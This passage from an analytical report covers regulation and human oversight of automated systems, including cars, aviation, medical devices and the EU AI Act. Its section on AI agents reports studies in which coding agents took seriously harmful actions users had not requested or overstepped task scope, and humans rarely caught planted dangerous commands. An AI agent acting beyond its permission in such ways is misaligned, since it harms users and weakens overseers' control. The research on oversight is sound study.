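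One remedy is to restrict a system to its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has proved reliable. Larwood and colleagues note that checking that these limits are correct is still an open research problem. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, argue that complex automated systems will always have some unknown conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and that evidence can lose its validity as the system and its surroundings change. They therefore want companies and regulators to keep assessing safety after a system enters service. Continued assessment is sensible, but it finds some problems only after they have put people at risk, so a new version should start with few vehicles or users.

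### How regulators propose to approve learned systems

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and sets out what developers should show about their data, the training and testing of their models, and the people who will use them. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work and provide evidence that its training data represent them. Evidence about how a model was made would thus count alongside evidence about how it performs, which is reasonable when testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate. But regulators can't calculate the number of failures per hour from evidence that a developer followed good practices.

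The consultation closed in February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, so the 2025 document did not by itself change what an airline or manufacturer has to do. It builds on the agency's earlier guidance, which dealt with models that stop learning before approval. A model that kept learning in service would be harder to approve, because the version in use would no longer be the one the authority had examined.

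The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further with updates. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they may bring. It can then make those changes without applying for approval again, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company might get permission to use images from a new make of scanner to retrain a program that reads X-rays, provided the new version still finds a stated share of tumours.

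The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, and that version was still current at the start of 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but the law that authorizes the plans is. The plans are useful because a manufacturer that needed a new approval for every improvement might leave a known fault in place for months.

A plan that tests only the software could miss a change in how well doctors work with it. Suppose an update halves the number of tumours the program misses, but those it still misses are of a kind that doctors also tend to overlook. The program would pass its test, but doctors would catch a smaller share of its errors than before. For any update that changes the kind of errors the program makes, the manufacturer could include a trial with doctors in the plan. If doctors caught all of 300 such errors, the rule of three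 would put the share they miss below about 1 per cent, provided they checked as carefully in the trial as they do at work.

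## Who regulates the person, the machine and the link between them?

The FDA can ask a manufacturer to test new software with doctors, but state boards license those doctors, and hospitals set their working conditions, including how many patients they see in a shift. American law divides responsibility for most human-automation systems in a similar way, which can leave no authority in charge of how well the person and the machine work together.

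| | Road vehicles | Aviation | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the machine? | Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards | The FAA's certification branch | The FDA, for most higher-risk devices |
| Who licenses the person? | States | The FAA's flight standards branch | State professional boards |
| Who governs daily operation? | States, through traffic laws and, in some states, permits for driverless cars | The FAA, through operating rules and oversight of airlines | Mainly hospitals, through their own policies |
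| Who examines the interaction? | Nobody routinely before sale | The FAA, when it certifies a cockpit and sets pilot training | The FDA reviews usability tests of some devices, and hospitals may check how staff use them |

Responsibility is most divided on the roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for new cars and can order a recall if it finds a defect, but it doesn't approve models before sale. Where it has set a standard, states can't impose a different one on the same aspect of a car's performance. States test and license drivers. This division worked reasonably well when cars did nothing without a driver. Software that steers is part of the car, so the federal government regulates it, but it also does work that states license people to do.

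The FAA has a role in every row of the table, but the 737 MAX showed that information can fail to reach the people who need it even within a single authority. The officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual worked on pilot training and did not know about its redesign. Even so, the FAA has to consider what training a new airliner requires before airlines fly it, while no American authority has to do the same for a new car.

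Congress has largely kept the FDA out of doctors' treatment decisions. In 2016 it also exempted some advisory software from regulation as a medical device, provided that doctors can examine the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The exemption makes sense if doctors actually check the reasoning, but the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT, in which planted errors misled trained doctors, gives some reason to doubt that they do.

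### Levels of automation as legal categories

For cars, the SAE levels often determine which rules apply. California requires a state permit to test or deploy a car with automation at Level 3 or above on public roads, but not at Level 2. Since manufacturers assign the levels themselves, they have a large say in which rules they must follow.

Canellas and Haga consider the levels of driving automation a poor basis for regulation, with Level 2 as the clearest example. A Level 2 driver has to supervise the automation and decide when it is appropriate to use. These are leftover tasks of the kind Bainbridge criticised, and nobody is required to check that they make sense together or that a person can keep doing them for long. Drivers may also struggle to judge when to switch the automation off, because that depends on limits they can't see.

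Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone on a two-person team whose colleague has the only copy of the instructions. The colleague may stop without notice, and the other person must then finish the job immediately and take all the blame if it goes wrong. A designer who uses the levels as a guide may focus on how much the machine does and neglect how it will work with the driver. A regulator may assume that people can do everything the definition assigns to them.

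There are still good reasons to keep the levels. Drivers, police and insurers need to know who has to watch the road, and the line between Levels 2 and 3 makes that clear more simply than any measure of teamwork could. Engineers and officials in many countries already use the same terms. A law based on how well people and automation cooperate would be hard to apply before a car is sold, since cooperation varies between drivers and changes with experience. Much of the criticism applies to regulators who rely too heavily on the levels rather than to the definitions.

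Regulators could use a car's automation level to assign duties, then require separate evidence that ordinary people can carry them out. For Level 2 cars, American regulators have mostly just assigned the duties. They sometimes object, though, when a manufacturer's conduct doesn't fit the level it has claimed. NHTSA, for example, wrote to Tesla about a function that recommended Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, to drivers who might be too drowsy to supervise it. The agency was concerned that the recommendation implied the car could drive safely without constant monitoring.

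### Two fatal crashes in hands-free Fords

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers of some Fords take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, as long as they keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which the drivers did not keep watching the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing the drivers of both. Both Fords were going faster than 70 miles per hour, and the investigators found no record of braking or steering by the car or the driver before either impact.

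In law, the people in the Fords were the drivers and had to watch the road. A camera tracked where they were looking and warned them after they had looked away for five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver alternated between looking at the screen in the middle of the dashboard (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and glancing at the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). His glances at the road were too short for him to recognise a stopped car, but each one reset the five-second timer.

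Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a stricter test for its top ratings. A car must warn drivers who look away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and the count resets only when they look at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met this test would probably have given him another warning. Another warning might not have saved anyone, because he had already received two in the same half-minute and gone back to the screen.

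The design also relied most on the driver in conditions the automation handled worst. Drivers could go hands-free at up to 80 miles per hour, but above 65 Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow down for stationary vehicles, because Ford worried that it would mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake suddenly. Ford did not specifically mention the 65-mile-per-hour limit in the owner's manual. It also told the NTSB that it would not expect automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to respond to a stopped car at high speed in the dark. At night, therefore, a driver could go hands-free at speeds where only their own attention was likely to prevent a collision with a stopped car.

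The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation because its driver was impaired by alcohol and was doing about 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone, which could have caused a crash in any car. But she was probably also using her phone. When investigators held a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the camera classified the person reading it as looking through the windscreen. Ford also allowed hands-free driving through the work zone at that speed.

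After the report, a Ford spokesperson told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about how Ford had designed the system. The NTSB also found no comprehensive federal guidelines for Level 2 systems. The Department of Transportation had issued four versions of its automated vehicle policy, but all four concentrated on Levels 3 to 5, which depend less on an attentive driver than Level 2 does.

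The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations but can't write rules. In 2017 it asked for standard data on how the automation and the driver were controlling the vehicle before a crash. NHTSA planned to propose such a requirement, then dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require cameras that detect repeated short glances away from the road and still detect distraction when a phone is in front of the driver. The European Union, by contrast, has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

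From September 2029, American rules will make the machine less dependent on the driver by requiring most new cars to be able to brake for a stationary car and avoid it completely at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, including at night. At higher speeds, the rules require only that the brakes come on. Even that could reduce the harm. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 miles per hour, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 miles per hour instead of 74. It estimated that this reduction in speed lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

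NHTSA can already treat a design as defective if it makes inattention too easy. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA has since upgraded an investigation of how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, after counting nine crashes, one of them fatal. But a defect investigation starts after cars are on the road, and it can take years.

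### The British approach

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates driver assistance from self-driving by whether a person has to monitor the driving. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to step in. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. If a car can't meet these conditions, the person behind the wheel is still the driver.

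Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take control but doesn't have to watch the road while the automation is driving. The car must give this person enough warning before they have to take over. Until then, a company is responsible for the driving and the person can't be prosecuted for it, though they still have other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. Other cars will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will oversee their journeys. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

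This is clearer than asking people to supervise a car that rarely needs them. But someone who has been reading a book can't take over at once, any more than Bainbridge's operators could, so the Act's protection depends on regulators allowing a realistic time for takeover. The Act also does little about the problem in San Antonio. Britain approved BlueCruise for its motorways in 2023, but the Act still treats the person using it as the driver.

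### UN rules on assisted and automated driving

Many countries, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union, use vehicle rules drawn up at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. According to its introduction, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor both the road and the system. The regulation also requires manufacturers to make the car check that drivers are paying attention.

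In January 2026, a UNECE working group approved amendments that would let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take both hands off the wheel only on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected strongly in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), arguing that drivers would pay less attention to a more capable car while remaining fully responsible for it, and that a camera can't tell whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

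Some governments also had doubts. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but thought the amendments might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each new version added permitted uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the last one. This reply explained the frequent changes but gave no evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The working group sent the amendments to a final vote in June 2026.

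The same June meetings produced the first global rules for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, record safety data in the car and keep monitoring performance after sale.

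The new global rules for self-driving cars don't cover assisted driving. A UNECE official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. Countries adopted them under two agreements. Members of one accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in Japan could be sold in Germany without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other, which has no such arrangement.

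### Who regulates remote assistants?

A remote assistant who tells a robotaxi that it is safe to cross a junction affects how the car drives but isn't driving it, so ordinary driver licensing doesn't clearly apply. Some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, which makes them even harder for an American state to regulate. The UN rules don't yet fill this gap. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UNECE group has listed remote assistance among the subjects missing from the original regulations.

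California deals with remote assistants through the company that employs them. Rules proposed by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2025) would make manufacturers meet requirements for the qualifications and training of remote drivers and remote assistants. Under the British Act, the licensed operator of a car with no user-in-charge has a role similar to the manufacturer's. Regulating the company is more practical than licensing assistants like drivers, because the company decides what they see on their screens and how many cars they have to help.

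A rule to prevent backlogs like the one in the San Francisco blackout would have to address staffing or how often cars need to ask for help, because training alone would not have prevented that one. California's 2026 rules partly address the consequences of a backlog. Emergency officials can now direct a company to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. That should keep more cars from entering, but it may not help with a car that is already stuck.

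### California bars Waymo from its freeways

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol "traffic break", in which officers slow or hold back traffic. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after Waymo's cars entered construction zones in May, and Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to fix the problem. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

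The DMV could act quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the department can revoke a permit if a company's cars pose an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". The DMV relied on the "imminent hazard" ground and did not have to wait for a crash. In Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, a Waymo spokesperson emphasises that the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries.

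No other authority was as well placed as the DMV to do this. The highway patrol can police a freeway but doesn't issue the permits, and the California Public Utilities Commission controls whether Waymo may carry passengers. NHTSA can order a nationwide recall, but first has to establish a defect. The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway driving everywhere else too, which affected five of its 13 operating areas in all (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to work on city streets, where, according to Fortune, they give more than half a million rides a week.

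The order was reasonable because the same kind of mistake had recurred after Waymo tried to correct it, road workers were at risk, and the DMV left the cars on the streets where their safety record is strongest. But the DMV's power to issue such orders is very broad. Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so a company can't easily tell in advance how much risk the DMV will tolerate.

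The department could not have used this power against BlueCruise, even after a fatal crash, because a Level 2 car doesn't need one of these permits. The department can act against misleading advertising, as it has with Tesla, or suspend a dangerous driver's licence, but neither would make the car better at detecting that its driver has stopped watching.

### Would a general regulator do better?

Some scholars have proposed new institutions to deal with automation across many fields. In 2014 the American law professor Ryan Calo suggested a Federal Robotics Commission, which would begin mainly by advising other agencies. In 2023 the British government decided against a new AI regulator and instead asked existing regulators to apply common principles in their own fields.

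Existing regulators know what people in their field can do, which is the main argument for relying on them. Airline pilots train on a particular aircraft and take regular tests, whereas someone can rent a car with an unfamiliar Level 2 system and drive off at once. A single rule on how much attention a machine may require would probably be too strict for cockpits or too lax for cars. Existing regulators also have accident records and powers they can use immediately, and the DMV kept Waymo off the freeway without a general AI law. A new body would have to coordinate with all of them, which could create more gaps.

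But a regulator's knowledge helps little if the regulator doesn't act on it. For nine years, the NTSB asked for better data on partly automated cars. It then closed its original recommendations as "unacceptable" and issued new ones. A general regulator might have pushed harder, but it would first have had to learn how people drive.

It seems better to give an existing regulator a clear duty to check how people use the machines it oversees. NHTSA is the obvious choice for Level 2 cars. It could start by requiring manufacturers to report how often their cars warn drivers to watch the road, since Ford already collects some of this information from owners who consent.

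## Does requiring a human overseer solve the problem?

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. This helps only if the overseer can notice the machine's mistakes and act on them. The requirement ensures that someone is there to catch failures, but it doesn't determine *m*, the share of failures the overseer misses.

### What Article 14 requires

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include programs that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess whether someone can repay a loan, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. It does not apply directly to cars or airliners, which the Act leaves to separate rules for those industries.

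The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | People watch poorly for rare faults |
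| (b) | Remain aware that they may rely on its output too much | They may know about automation bias and still show it |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | A wrong answer may come with a convincing explanation |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | They may not know when to override it |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Some machines have no safe way to stop quickly |

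Clause (b) is the weakest because it only requires awareness, while the others give the overseer information or a power. Pakistani doctors followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output even though they had all completed training in the use of AI.

Paragraph 5 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check helps less when the same blurred photograph misleads both people. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

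The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses a system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore use a hiring program that was on the market before December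 2027 for many years without Article 14 ever applying to it, as long as the program's design didn't change significantly.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions. They need the ability to change what happens (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, which exhaustion or illness can take away, and intentions that fit the role. In practice, an overseer has to notice a problem, understand it, have time to deal with it, have the authority to act and be willing to use it.

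Overseeing an AI hiring system is demanding work for a recruiter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a system in which one AI module transcribes what applicants say and another evaluates them. The main risk is that the transcription module makes more errors with certain applicants, so the second module evaluates them on answers they did not give. The recruiter can ignore the evaluation and assess the applicant independently.

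A recruiter can't tell from a low score alone whether the applicant interviewed poorly or the transcript was garbled. A recruiter who reviews only the applicants the program recommends will never see the people it wrongly rejected.

Understanding the problem is even harder. Someone who sees three bad transcripts in a week may blame poor microphones, while an analyst who compares thousands could find that the errors are concentrated among people with a particular accent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore adds two more groups of overseers, who look for faults across the whole system and can switch off the evaluation module.

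A human overseer may not have enough time to review each case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the recruiter has to process 96 applicants in an eight-hour day, or one every five minutes. If each recorded interview lasts 20 minutes, the recruiter could watch only 24 in a day, leaving no time for the other 72 applicants.

The recruiter may have formal authority to override the program but be penalized for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the program should not harm a person's career in workplaces that measure how many cases people process. If a manager demands a written explanation for every override but not for agreement, most recruiters will learn to agree. Recruiters also have to be willing to act for the right reasons, since one prejudiced against some applicants could use the same authority to reject people whom the program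 had scored fairly.

These requirements form a chain. If the recruiter meets each of the five in nine cases out of ten where the earlier ones are met, the share of errors they correct is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

About four in ten errors would get through, even though no single step looks bad. Article 14 deals mainly with the first two steps and with the formal power to override, and the employer controls most of the rest.

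### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 of these policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can defend a doubtful program by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the company that sold the algorithm can argue that the algorithm only gives advice.

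Some of the evidence for the first flaw comes from a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes. They asked people to make judgments about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score anchored on it, and in some conditions seeing it increased the racial disparity in their decisions.

Oversight rules can also create a loophole. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that some protections in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company that adds a person might escape them, even if that person approves everything. Regulators know about this risk, and the British data protection authority insists that human input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues object that organisations rarely explain how they achieve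 this. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) describes a similar pattern in five case studies of American and European law, where lawmakers who simply put a person into an automated process or took one out tended to leave the value they wanted to protect more exposed than before.

Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision to use one and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

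The best argument for requiring a human overseer is that oversight can be worthwhile even if people miss most errors. An overseer who catches one wrongful arrest in five still prevents some serious harm. People can also use information the machine lacks. A recruiter may remember that an applicant's internet connection kept failing, which the program could have misclassified as hesitation.

People affected by a decision can also appeal to the overseer. Handling appeals differs from monitoring because the person who complains has already noticed the problem and can explain it. The official can then spend an hour on one disputed case instead of five minutes on each of 96. Appeals work only if people know that a machine was involved. Article 26 will require organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used to make or assist decisions about them.

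Green's first argument is therefore convincing against rules that rely on routine review, but much less so against a right of appeal. His second is harder to prove because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight rule. Some might have abandoned a bad algorithm, and others might have used it with no person involved. His demand for evidence makes sense in either case, and a supporter of Article 14 could accept it. For example, an employer could insert garbled transcripts into a recruiter's usual work and count how many the recruiter catches.

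### Do people catch the mistakes of AI agents?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding files, editing them and running commands. Most are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, but many need a person's permission before they act, so they provide much new evidence on oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use. Of these, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

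*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes software, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably for safe actions, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding task, and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated check on the same commands.

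| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, whereas they would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to its mistakes. Using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The assumption that the two fail independently is wrong here, much as it was in the example of the car camera and the driver in fog.

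Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the automated check the default for many customers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked too many harmless ones would still have scored well. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

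Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have chosen differently for risky work.

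Other research helps explain why people approve harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" doesn't show what the program contains. Some reports involved both problems.

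Better displays may not be enough to make human oversight reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. When shown the usual list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. That added confidence may make overseers harder to correct.

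Another idea is to have users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared this design with two others and found that it blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond what the task required, though only one of the two differences was statistically reliable. Agents carried out 148 such actions under this design, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled the decision in advance, and the rest postponed it. Firmer rules may still work. A complete ban on actions involving private data would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking anything the task needed.

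People do better when they have fewer and more important decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting a task, but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. They may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, but the higher figure suggests that they read plans and form opinions about them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users let Claude Code run without approval more often than new users do (in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20), but also interrupt it more often (in about 9 per cent of steps, compared with 5). Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether they intervene in time.

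Most of this evidence comes from software developers, who can often undo a mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that controlled studies of oversight have mostly used artificial tasks, and that research on real workplaces is only beginning. For now, the evidence gives little support for requiring a person to approve each action. It gives more support for automated checks on routine actions, with people deciding on plans and the few steps that would be hard to reverse. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

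### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who can't prevent a failure may still be blamed for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the operator is closest to the accident and easiest to identify.

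Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures, although it also found systemic problems at the plant.

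The operators' mistake made the accident worse, so it is fair to mention it. But Elish argues that the people who designed the control room and ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters also had control, and received less of the blame.

Overseers seem to feel the difference between real and nominal control. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those given no meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had contributed less to the crash. An organisation that gives its overseers no real choice may therefore also weaken their sense that the outcome depends on them.

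### The Tempe crash

Elish opens her article with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, enough time for the car to travel about a foot at 39 miles per hour.

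The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines both the operator and the company. The investigators named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her personal phone throughout the trip. FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* reports that she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said that she was listening to it, not watching.

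The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about complacency. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* adds that the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off while Uber's system was driving. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The operator was therefore almost the only protection against software mistakes.

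Uber expressed regret, said it had improved its safety programme and reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Visual Expert, a human factors consultant's website, criticises the NTSB for accepting that people are bad at monitoring automation and then naming a failure to monitor as the probable cause. This objection would be strong if the operator's mind had merely wandered, but she could have put her phone away, so she did have control over one cause of the crash.

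Uber controlled more of the factors that led to the collision than the operator did. It could have left the emergency braking on, kept a second person in the car or checked more often whether its operators were watching the road. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber* reports that the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company. The NTSB criticised both Uber and the operator, but only the operator faced a criminal penalty, so Elish's idea fits the criminal case better than the NTSB's investigation.

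### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide responsibility between a driver and a company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

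Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, so it would not brake for an obstacle. McGee's mental model of the car was wrong on this point. He testified that he had expected it to warn him and brake. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

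In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

The two sides agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but they disagree about whether that means Tesla's share of the compensation or the full amount. If it means Tesla's share, the limit is $129 million and Tesla owes $172 million in all. If it means the full amount, the limit is $387 million and the jury's award stands.

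Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was listed as pending in the summer of 2026 in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla. The Chamber objects that the verdict would create a legal duty to install nonstandard features in cars. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

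Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not pay punitive damages when the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". Punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, so the driver's larger share of responsibility doesn't by itself rule them out. The appeal court has to decide whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough under Florida law.

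### Matching responsibility to control

A jury has to divide damages into shares that add up to 100 per cent, but one party's ability to prevent a crash doesn't reduce another's. McGee could have prevented the Key Largo crash by watching the road, and Tesla might have prevented it by keeping Autopilot off roads like that one. In Tempe, the operator could have put her phone away, and Uber could have left the emergency braking on.

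Courts and investigators should therefore ask what each party could reasonably have changed, instead of looking for whoever was most at fault and excusing the rest. The answer also affects future safety, because a manufacturer can change every car it sells, while a driver who learns from a crash changes only their own habits. But drivers still need a reason to pay attention, so courts and investigators shouldn't excuse them whenever a company could have done more.

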